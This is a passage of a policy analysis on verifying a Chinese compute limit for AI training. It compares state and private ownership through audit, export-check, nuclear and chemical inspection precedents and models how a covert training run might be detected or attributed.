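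A state data centre could do the same with its job records. The audit agreement shows that Beijing can order organisations to hand over unredacted files quickly, which would help inspectors compare a telecom's scheduling records with its declared training runs. It shows little about whether those records would be accurate. The PCAOB's inspectors could work from papers in Hong Kong, but AI inspectors would also have to enter the data centre and count the chips.

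### The state companies that left New York

On 12 August 2022, two weeks before the agreement, PetroChina, Sinopec, Sinopec Shanghai Petrochemical, China Life Insurance and Aluminum Corporation of China announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. American regulators had flagged all five in May for failing to meet auditing standards, according to *Five Chinese state-owned companies, under scrutiny in US, will delist from NYSE*. The companies cited low trading volumes, high costs and regulatory issues, according to the South China Morning Post's *China Life Insurance, PetroChina and Sinopec to delist from NYSE*. China's securities regulator said it respected their decisions, China Daily reported.

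Five state companies made the same announcement on the same day, so the decision seems to have been made above them. In a speech that May, YJ Fischer of the US Securities and Exchange Commission had already raised the possibility that companies China considered too sensitive might leave US exchanges so that the rest could comply. Leaving may not have protected the five companies' old accounts, since the PCAOB inspects finished audits, but it would keep future ones out of the inspectors' reach.

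China Eastern and China Southern Airlines complicate that explanation. The two state-owned airlines announced in January 2023 that they would delist from New York, a month after the PCAOB had reported full access and lifted the threat of a trading ban. They cited the cost of a listing that accounted for few of their shares, according to Caixin's *Chinese State-Owned Airlines Join Exodus From NY Trading* (2023). That may have been the real reason, or Beijing may have decided that it wanted no central state company under American inspection, even after it had let the inspectors in.

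Either way, all the state companies left. The table below combines three counts from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, with a later report.

| Date | Chinese companies listed in the US | Of which state-owned at national level |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | 217 | 13 |
| May 2021 | 248 | 8 |
| March 2025 | 286 | None by mid-2025 |

The first two rows come from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chinese Companies Listed on Major U.S. Stock Exchanges* (2020) and its 2021 update. The 2025 total is from the commission's 2025 edition, and the absence of state companies from Benzinga's *From NYSE to Hong Kong*.

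China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom were three of the five companies that disappeared between the first two counts, but they left for a different reason. In November 2020 President Trump banned Americans from investing in companies that the US government had linked to the Chinese military, and the exchange removed the three in 2021. They were gone before the audit agreement and never had to choose between opening their auditors' files and leaving, so their departure doesn't show how they would respond to inspectors.

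Moving a data centre out of China would be harder than delisting a company from a stock exchange. But Beijing could take a cluster outside an AI agreement that exempted military sites by transferring it from a telecom to the army or classifying its work. At a state company, Beijing could do this with an internal order, whereas a private owner would probably expect compensation for its chips.

### Whether audit access has lasted

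By September 2025, the PCAOB was in its fourth year of inspecting audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, according to a board member's speech, *Financial Statement Auditors*. It had reported critical findings at every firm, which suggests the inspections were more than a formality. But about 70 companies from mainland China had listed in the United States that year, and most used auditors based outside China. The board member said the PCAOB would look closely at this. An auditor outside China is easier to visit, though it may depend on staff or papers inside the country.

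In February 2026 Paul Atkins, the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, told senators that new PCAOB members would look into suspicions that China might be gaming the agreement (Roland, *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*, 2026). He wanted to know whether access was "robust" (Bloomberg Tax, *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins*, 2026). The PCAOB has not withdrawn its finding of full access.

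That October the board's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China and watched PCAOB staff inspect audits in Shanghai, according to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026). The inspectors had worked from Hong Kong in 2022, so China had since let them work on the mainland. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) describes the trip as part of an effort to sustain the 2022 agreement, which both governments evidently still thought worth keeping four years after it was signed.

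### Checks on exported goods

American officials sometimes visit a foreign buyer to confirm that it has the goods it ordered and uses them as it promised. An official might compare the serial number on a machine at a laboratory in Nanjing with the one on the export papers. Inspectors would do much the same to check a list of AI chips, so these visits are the closest precedent for the simplest part of an AI inspection.

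China's commerce ministry arranges these end-use checks and sends its own officials along, under an understanding the two governments reached in 2004. It does so whether the buyer is state-owned or private. Before October 2022 the ministry often failed to schedule the checks. Getting it to take part was "challenging to say the least", according to *US Drops New Export Controls*, a client note from the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

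On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department gave the ministry 60 days from each request to let a check take place. If it missed that deadline, American officials would begin adding the buyer to the Unverified List, which makes it harder to buy American goods. After another 60 days they would begin moving the buyer to the much harsher Entity List, as JD Supra's *New BIS Policy Cracks Down* explains. The rule, in the Federal Register (2022), made a "sustained lack of cooperation by the host government" grounds for that move, so a Chinese company could lose its American suppliers because its government hadn't cooperated.

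The department added 31 Chinese organisations to the Unverified List that day and removed nine. For buyers already on the list, the second 60-day period also began immediately, giving them until 6 December, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*. In mid-December the department removed 27 organisations, most of them Chinese, after verifying them, according to *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies*. It removed 27 more, all Chinese, in August 2023. The ministry had evidently started to arrange the visits, and given the timing, the deadline is the most likely reason.

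On the public record, ownership doesn't explain which companies got off the list. One of the 31 additions was Yangtze Memory Technologies, a state-owned maker of memory chips, according to JD Supra's *BIS Announces New End-Use Check Policy*. The United States put it on the Entity List in December because officials feared that it would supply Huawei and another restricted company, so its case doesn't show that state firms refused visits. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of how long state and private buyers waited.

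These checks would be a poor model for catching a training run, even with the 60-day deadline. In that time an operator could complete two-thirds of a 90-day run, or return missing chips to the address on the export papers. The visits also cover only declared American goods, so inspectors couldn't check the Huawei chips in a new state data centre and would have little to check at the supercomputing centres already under American trade restrictions.

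### Nuclear and chemical plants

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verify all their nuclear material. China is exempt because it is one of five countries that the treaty recognises as nuclear-armed. It offered in 1985 to open some civilian facilities anyway, and its agreement with the agency took effect in 1989. China lists the eligible facilities, the agency picks which ones to inspect, and China can remove a facility from the list.

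The agency has selected a power reactor at Qinshan, a small research reactor at Tsinghua University and a uranium enrichment plant in Shaanxi province that uses Russian centrifuges. All three belong to the state. The enrichment plant is the most useful comparison, because its centrifuges are commercially sensitive and similar ones could make material for bombs. Inspectors there use a method that several countries developed for centrifuge plants in the early 1980s. They can check what the plant produces and have some access to the centrifuge halls, but the method limits what they learn about the centrifuges' design.

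State ownership hasn't prevented China from hosting regular inspections of a sensitive plant. But the inspections are a weak test of whether China would reveal a violation, because it may legally make nuclear weapons elsewhere and so has little reason to cheat at a civilian plant that it chose to offer. The agency has not selected China's enrichment plants that use Chinese centrifuges. An AI agreement on the same terms would let inspectors into a few telecom data centres that Beijing had nominated. They could verify every chip in them without learning whether a forbidden training run was under way somewhere else.

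China has also let a voluntary nuclear disclosure lapse. It used to report its stock of civilian plutonium to the IAEA each year, as eight other countries did. Its last report covered the end of 2016, and it had filed no others by 2024. During that time, a state-owned company was building plants that would separate more plutonium. China gave no clear explanation. The telecoms could stop reporting their compute totals in the same way.

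The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better model for an AI agreement because it binds every member to the same ban. China joined when the treaty took effect in 1997. It declares the plants that make or use certain chemicals above set quantities, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons chooses which to visit. Its inspectors have visited Chinese plants hundreds of times. They give as little as 48 hours' notice for the more dangerous industrial chemicals and 120 hours for others, far less than the 60 days an American export official may wait.

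Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors make routine visits only to declared plants. The US State Department's annual compliance reports have questioned whether China fully declared its past chemical weapons programme, and have raised concerns about Chinese research on toxins and drugs that could serve as weapons. The convention allows challenge inspections to settle such doubts, but no member is known to have requested one. A government may fear that inspectors will find nothing, or that the accused country will demand a visit to one of the accuser's laboratories in return.

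China has agreed on paper to accept challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that doesn't show how it would respond if inspectors asked to enter a state supercomputing centre.

### Tracking and shutdown functions in chips

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers to require tracking functions in exported chips. It also said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no evidence that the H20 contained either function. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or a "kill switch".

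The lawmakers had proposed a requirement for chips to report where they were. One way to do this is to time messages between a chip and a server at a known location. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 200 kilometres of the server:

greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

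A slow reply proves less, because the network could have caused the delay. Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built software that could estimate a chip's location in roughly this way, and said customers could choose whether to install it.

Inspectors could use the same technique to confirm that declared chips hadn't left Qingyang. The summons therefore suggests that Beijing may see chip-level monitoring as a foreign intelligence tool. But the Cyberspace Administration objected to functions that another country might impose for its own purposes. Under a training limit, China would have agreed to the monitoring, could examine the software and might demand the same of American data centres. Nobody knows whether those terms would satisfy Beijing.

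Ownership seems to have made little difference here either. Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had discouraged companies from buying the H20, and objected most strongly to its use in government or national security work, whether by state enterprises or private firms. But Beijing's later order to remove foreign chips singled out state-funded data centres. That would leave fewer Nvidia chips where foreign inspectors might most want to use such a function.

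### Comparing state and private owners

None of these cases isolates the effect of state ownership. That would require comparing two similar organisations, one state-owned and one private, that faced the same inspectors with the same right of access.

The audit dispute offers the closest comparison between state and private companies. The American law applied equally to PetroChina and Alibaba, yet all the national state companies had left the US exchanges by 2025, while Alibaba and many other private companies were still there. But the two groups also differed in how much they needed a US listing. PetroChina could easily raise money in Shanghai and Hong Kong, and few of its shares traded in New York, whereas many private technology companies had relied on American capital to grow. The state companies were also concentrated in industries such as oil, aviation and telecoms, which Beijing might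 consider sensitive whoever owned them.

Private ownership did not protect Didi, a ride-hailing company, from Beijing. Didi, which held detailed records of journeys in Chinese cities, listed in New York in June 2021, and within days the Cyberspace Administration began investigating its handling of data. According to press reports, regulators asked its executives to plan a withdrawal from New York. Didi left in June 2022, two months before the oil companies announced their own departure. Beijing needed a public investigation and nearly a year to get Didi to leave, while the five state companies announced their exits together, with no public dispute.

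Chemical inspections could provide a better comparison, but outsiders can't make it because the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons keeps its inspection reports confidential. The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules depend on the chemical and the quantity, and they cover state-owned, private and foreign-owned plants in China. The reports would show whether state plants were slower to admit inspectors or covered more of their equipment than the others.

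China's willingness to allow foreign inspection seems to have depended more on what foreign governments could threaten to withhold than on who owned the site. China opened its audit papers when private companies risked losing their American investors, and began arranging end-use checks when buyers risked losing American parts. Similar threats would have less force against the state telecoms, because they have already lost their New York listings and their new state-funded data centres reportedly can't use Nvidia's chips anyway. If China signed a training limit and then kept inspectors out of a telecom's data centre, other governments would probably have to restrict something else that Beijing valued, such as private Chinese developers' access to foreign chips and customers.

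## The same violation under a state owner and a private owner

Suppose China agreed to a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP, and a developer there then trained a model on 100,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days. At 35% utilisation, the run would use about 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 27 times the ceiling. A state telecom or a private company might own the chips, and Beijing might be trying to enforce the limit or evade it.

Few owners could attempt a run of this size. It needs about 99 EFLOPS at 16-bit precision, more than the 70.8 that China Telecom owns. The clusters that the telecoms report have around 10,000 chips each, so a telecom would have to build a new cluster or link several old ones. A private owner may be closer to having enough, since the campus at Ulanqab that possibly serves ByteDance already has an estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents. Building a new cluster with Huawei chips would take about 16,000 servers.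 At the 2 million yuan that China Telecom paid per AI server in 2023–24, they would cost roughly 33 billion yuan, more than half of what China Telecom and China Unicom together invested in the first half of 2026.

In the table, plain entries follow from how Chinese institutions work now, and entries in italics are assumptions.

| | State telecom, Beijing enforcing | Private company, Beijing enforcing | Private company, Beijing evading | State telecom, Beijing evading |
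|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must know | *The customer's engineers, and perhaps a few site managers* | *The company's leaders and engineers* | *The company's leaders and engineers, and some officials* | *The telecom's leaders, some officials, and engineers from other firms* |
| Who can stop it | The telecom's headquarters or the grid company | The owner, or the grid company if the owner refuses | Beijing, *or the owner by refusing to take part* | Beijing |
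| Who has records | The telecom, its customer and the grid company | The owner and the grid company | The owner and the grid company | The telecom and the grid company |
| Who might report it | *Staff or rival telecoms, to Beijing* | *Staff or competitors, to Beijing* | *Staff, investors or suppliers, to foreigners* | *Staff, to foreigners* |

### When Beijing is enforcing the limit

A provincial branch of a state telecom could break the limit without anyone in Beijing wanting it to. At DataCanvas's list price, renting out that many chips for 90 days would bring in about 12 billion yuan, which would be strongly tempting even after a heavy discount. The branch couldn't hide the cluster from headquarters, which would have paid for it. But headquarters might know only the customer's name and the number of chips.

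State ownership could make the run easier to stop and harder to report. Once somebody reported it, Beijing could end it with one order to the telecom. But a regulator might hesitate to report it, because the telecoms' chairmen hold the rank of vice-minister, well above the head of a provincial communications regulator. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a forum post on how AI treaties might fail, argues that Chinese regulators lack independence and face pressure from the central government, local governments and companies. Large private companies have political friends too, but their executives don't outrank the regulator in the same hierarchy.

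With a private owner, Beijing would need to know whether the company had declared all its chips and whether it was using them as declared. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calls these questions completeness and correctness. Electricity records help most with completeness. Parshall calculates that even 16 H100s, with cooling, would draw about 26 kW around the clock, as much as 20 American homes.

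Utilities have found hidden loads of that size. Cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 GWh a year by the early 2010s, and Parshall estimates that each site used 20 to 40 kW. The utility BC Hydro compared readings from about 9,000 devices to find where power was disappearing, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. China's main grid companies are state-owned, so Beijing could order a similar search.

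Looking for missing power would work less well against a company that paid its bills, because no power would be missing. A violator could also put its chips behind the meter of a larger customer. Parshall assumes that such a host must use at least five times as much power as the hidden chips. The hypothetical training run would draw about 150 MW, so its host would have to use at least 750 MW, which few factories do. A private owner would probably do better to run the cluster openly and describe the training as chatbot traffic. Beijing would then have to check whether that description was correct, and it couldn't do so from electricity totals alone.

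*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes some measures that suit a government in this position. Police could pose as recruiters for a secret project to catch researchers or chip owners willing to join. Leaders could also declare publicly that working on a covert project is a serious offence, even on a superior's orders. This would matter most inside a state telecom, where an engineer might otherwise assume that an instruction from above was legal.

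### When Beijing is evading the limit

If Beijing had ordered the training run, it wouldn't send police to catch the people doing it or show foreigners the grid company's records. *How to Catch a GPU* assumes that each country's domestic enforcement works, and leaves open how the United States and China would check each other's.

A private company's leaders would probably cooperate with Beijing, though this is an assumption. But the company might have foreign investors, staff abroad and suppliers who answer to other governments. Indictments and investigative journalism have exposed much of the chip smuggling that Epoch AI counts, and a private cluster of smuggled chips could be exposed the same way. A state telecom that bought its chips from Huawei would leave no foreign middleman to prosecute.

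A state telecom would involve fewer outsiders in supplying and financing the cluster, but it would probably need outside engineers. China Telecom has trained its own language models, but many of China's leading developers work at private companies. Scher and Thiergart estimate that only hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI or advanced chips, and suggest keeping track of them. If two hundred engineers left DeepSeek and Alibaba within a few months and stopped publishing, foreign intelligence agencies might notice. Private ownership would hide the staffing better, because the engineers could stay in their jobs and train the model on their employer's chips.

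A state owner can afford to spend more on secrecy than a private one. Teague and colleagues conclude that an underwater data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents would make sense only for an operator that cared more about concealment than about cost or performance. A private company would be unlikely to choose one without a subsidy.

A violator that spread the training over two years would need only about 12,300 H100s to do the work of 100,000 in 90 days. By Parshall's figures they would draw around 20 MW, so the host would need to use about 100 MW. Each of China Telecom's 16 large campuses would use roughly that much power if it ran near full capacity. The model would be two years late, and rivals might have found much better methods by then.

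A 90-day run would be harder to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that satellites reliably reveal undisguised data centres above about 10 MW. It describes a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents as difficult to hide even with deliberate effort, but can't rule one out. Beijing could also use a site that foreigners already knew about and lie about the work done there.

That would leave the staff as the main risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* expects that some people on a secret project would report it because they feared the result. Rewards could motivate others. Baker and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which awarded whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023, but they also warn that a government could block or alter informants' messages. An engineer in Inner Mongolia would also struggle to collect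 or spend a foreign reward.

### Combining the chances of detection

A foreign government would look for the run in several ways at once. If the methods are independent, so that a failure of one doesn't affect the chance that another fails, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

Each p is the chance that one method detects the run. The formula multiplies the chances that each method fails, then subtracts the result from one. Two methods that each have a 50% chance would together detect the run 75% of the time.

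The percentages below are invented to show the arithmetic. "No interference" means that Beijing leaves the records and the staff alone.

| Source of evidence | No interference | Private owner, Beijing evading | State owner, Beijing evading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Foreign chip and bank records | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Electricity records | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Job records | 40% | 8% | 0% |
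| Informants | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Combined chance | 88% | 65% | 57% |

In both evasion columns, Beijing makes the electricity records useless. The 8% for a private owner's job records is the original 40% multiplied by an assumed one-in-five chance that the company won't falsify them. The lower figure for informants at a state telecom reflects a guess that fewer outsiders would know about the violation. With these numbers, Beijing's control of the records reduces the foreign government's chance of detecting the violation far more than the change of owner does. Different guesses could widen or close the eight-point gap between the owners.

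More Chinese records wouldn't necessarily help. Suppose a foreign government received three sets, each with a 50% chance of exposing the run. The formula gives a combined chance of 87.5%. But if one office in Beijing prepared all three, and they were either all honest or all false, the true chance would still be 50%. Even if an inspector found that the scheduler's logs matched the electricity bills, that office might have falsified both.

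The formula also leaves out how one source can make another more useful. Satellite images of a town, for example, would be much more useful if an informant had named that town. But more sources also bring more false alarms. If five methods each had a 10% chance of wrongly flagging an honest site, about 41% of honest sites would be flagged by at least one. Beijing could then point to these past mistakes when foreigners found a real violation.

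The draft treaty would have the United States and China each verify compliance independently, alongside the joint inspectorate. Under the formula, this adds most when each country collects its own evidence, and little when both analyse figures from the same Chinese office.

### Whether the violation would count as China's

If foreigners found the training run, Beijing might say that a company had acted on its own. The usual rules for deciding whether a state is responsible are the articles on state responsibility by the International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of legal experts. The General Assembly took note of the articles that December, but they are not a treaty and have never been opened for signature, as Lexology notes. Berne Union's *State responsibility for acts of SOEs* nevertheless treats them as an authoritative guide to whether a state is responsible for its companies'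 acts.

A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. State ownership alone does not make a company's conduct attributable to the state. Three of the articles provide the main tests for attribution.

| Article | Test | How it might apply |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Is the body an organ of the state, at any level of government? | Yes for a ministry, the army or a city government; possibly for a supercomputing centre; probably not for a telecom |
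| 5 | Does the law give the body governmental powers, and was it using them? | Possibly, if a telecom was allocating compute on the state's behalf; probably not if it was renting chips to a customer |
| 8 | Was the body in fact acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control? | Yes for either owner, if Beijing ordered the run |

Courts have applied Article 8 strictly. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but held that it would be responsible for their acts only if it had effective control of the operations in question. The court confirmed that approach in 2007 in a case about the genocide at Srebrenica. The Party's power to appoint China Mobile's chairman would therefore probably not be enough. A foreign government would need evidence about the training run itself, such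 as a written order or an intercepted call, and might not want to reveal how it got that evidence.

Beijing Urban Construction Group, a Chinese state-owned builder, has already benefited from this distinction. It brought a claim against Yemen over an airport terminal, and Yemen objected that the company was an arm of the Chinese state. In 2017 the arbitrators let the claim proceed because the company had been working as a commercial contractor. A state telecom that rented out chips could similarly argue that it was acting commercially.

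China would find it harder to blame a rogue manager at a public body than at a private company. Under Article 7, a state is responsible when its organ, or a body using governmental powers, acts in that capacity, even if the people involved disobeyed orders. If a supercomputing centre counted as an organ, its director's disobedience wouldn't clear China of responsibility, though a telecom manager's disobedience might if the telecom was acting commercially.

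Other governments would also ask whether the excuse was believable. A manager might secretly lend out the 3,700 H100s needed to reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, but no branch manager could buy 16,000 servers and connect 150 MW of power without headquarters noticing. Beijing could still claim that the cluster had a permitted purpose and that the manager had misused it. Blaming ByteDance would be easier, because ByteDance has its own chips, engineers and commercial reasons to cheat. State ownership would help Beijing keep the run secret, but Beijing would find it harder to claim afterwards that it hadn't known.

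Governments sometimes accept a doubtful excuse. In 2004 Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had run a Pakistani state nuclear laboratory, confessed on television to passing nuclear technology to other countries and said his government hadn't authorised it. President Musharraf pardoned him the next day. The United States, which needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, publicly accepted that the Pakistani government wasn't involved. Many analysts doubted that Khan could have done it without help from the army.

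Negotiators could avoid much of this argument by making each country responsible for every large training run on its territory, whoever owned the chips. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 does this for space activities, including those of private companies. China would then be in breach even if a manager had deceived Beijing. Other governments could judge China's intentions by what it did next, such as whether it let inspectors question the manager and watch the model being deleted.

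### If China gathered its chips at one site

Ownership would matter less if Beijing pooled the chips of state and private companies. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) imagine this in their scenario *AI 2027*. They call much of it guesswork, so it can illustrate the effects of concentration but can't show that China would choose to concentrate its chips. According to official figures for 2026, the system is much more scattered.

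In the scenario, China starts to nationalise AI research in mid-2026. Its best researchers gradually join a collective led by DeepCent, an invented company, which can soon use almost half the country's AI compute. The government creates a protected zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, on the east coast, and sends it more than 80% of new chips. By February 2027 the zone has 2 million H100-equivalents and draws 2 GW of power. China has cut the zone's outside network connections and divided its staff into separate groups. American cyberattacks do little damage.

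Foreign governments could hardly miss a 2 GW site, but they couldn't tell from finding it what the chips were doing. The hypothetical training run would use only 5% of the chips, too few to show up in satellite-based estimates of the site's power. Inspectors who accounted for 95% of the chips' time might miss it too.

Far more people would know that the site existed than would know about the training run. Builders and electricians could work there for years without learning what anyone was training. Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario includes a similar secret on the American side, where 250 people (200 employees of the leading developer and 50 officials) know what its newest model can do, and several of them are spies.

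The detection formula also applies to people. If each of 250 people had a 0.5% chance of revealing the secret, the chance that at least one would do so is about 71%. With 1,000 people, it is over 99%. These numbers are also illustrative, and people's chances of revealing the secret wouldn't be independent. In the scenario, the Chinese researchers eventually live inside the protected zone, where guards could watch all of them at once. An informant there would struggle to reach a foreign inspector. But moving the country's best researchers to one place would be conspicuous, and a spy among them could learn more than a spy at an ordinary telecom campus.

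A single site would make it easier for Beijing to obey the limit if it wanted to. It would have one power supply to cut and one set of managers to supervise, and foreign inspectors could stay there permanently. If Beijing decided to break the limit, though, inspectors would have very little time to react. With all 2 million chips working on one run at 35% utilisation, the site would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about four hours. It would finish the entire hypothetical run in 108 hours, which is also the longest the Chemical Weapons Convention allows a country to keep challenge inspectors outside a site.
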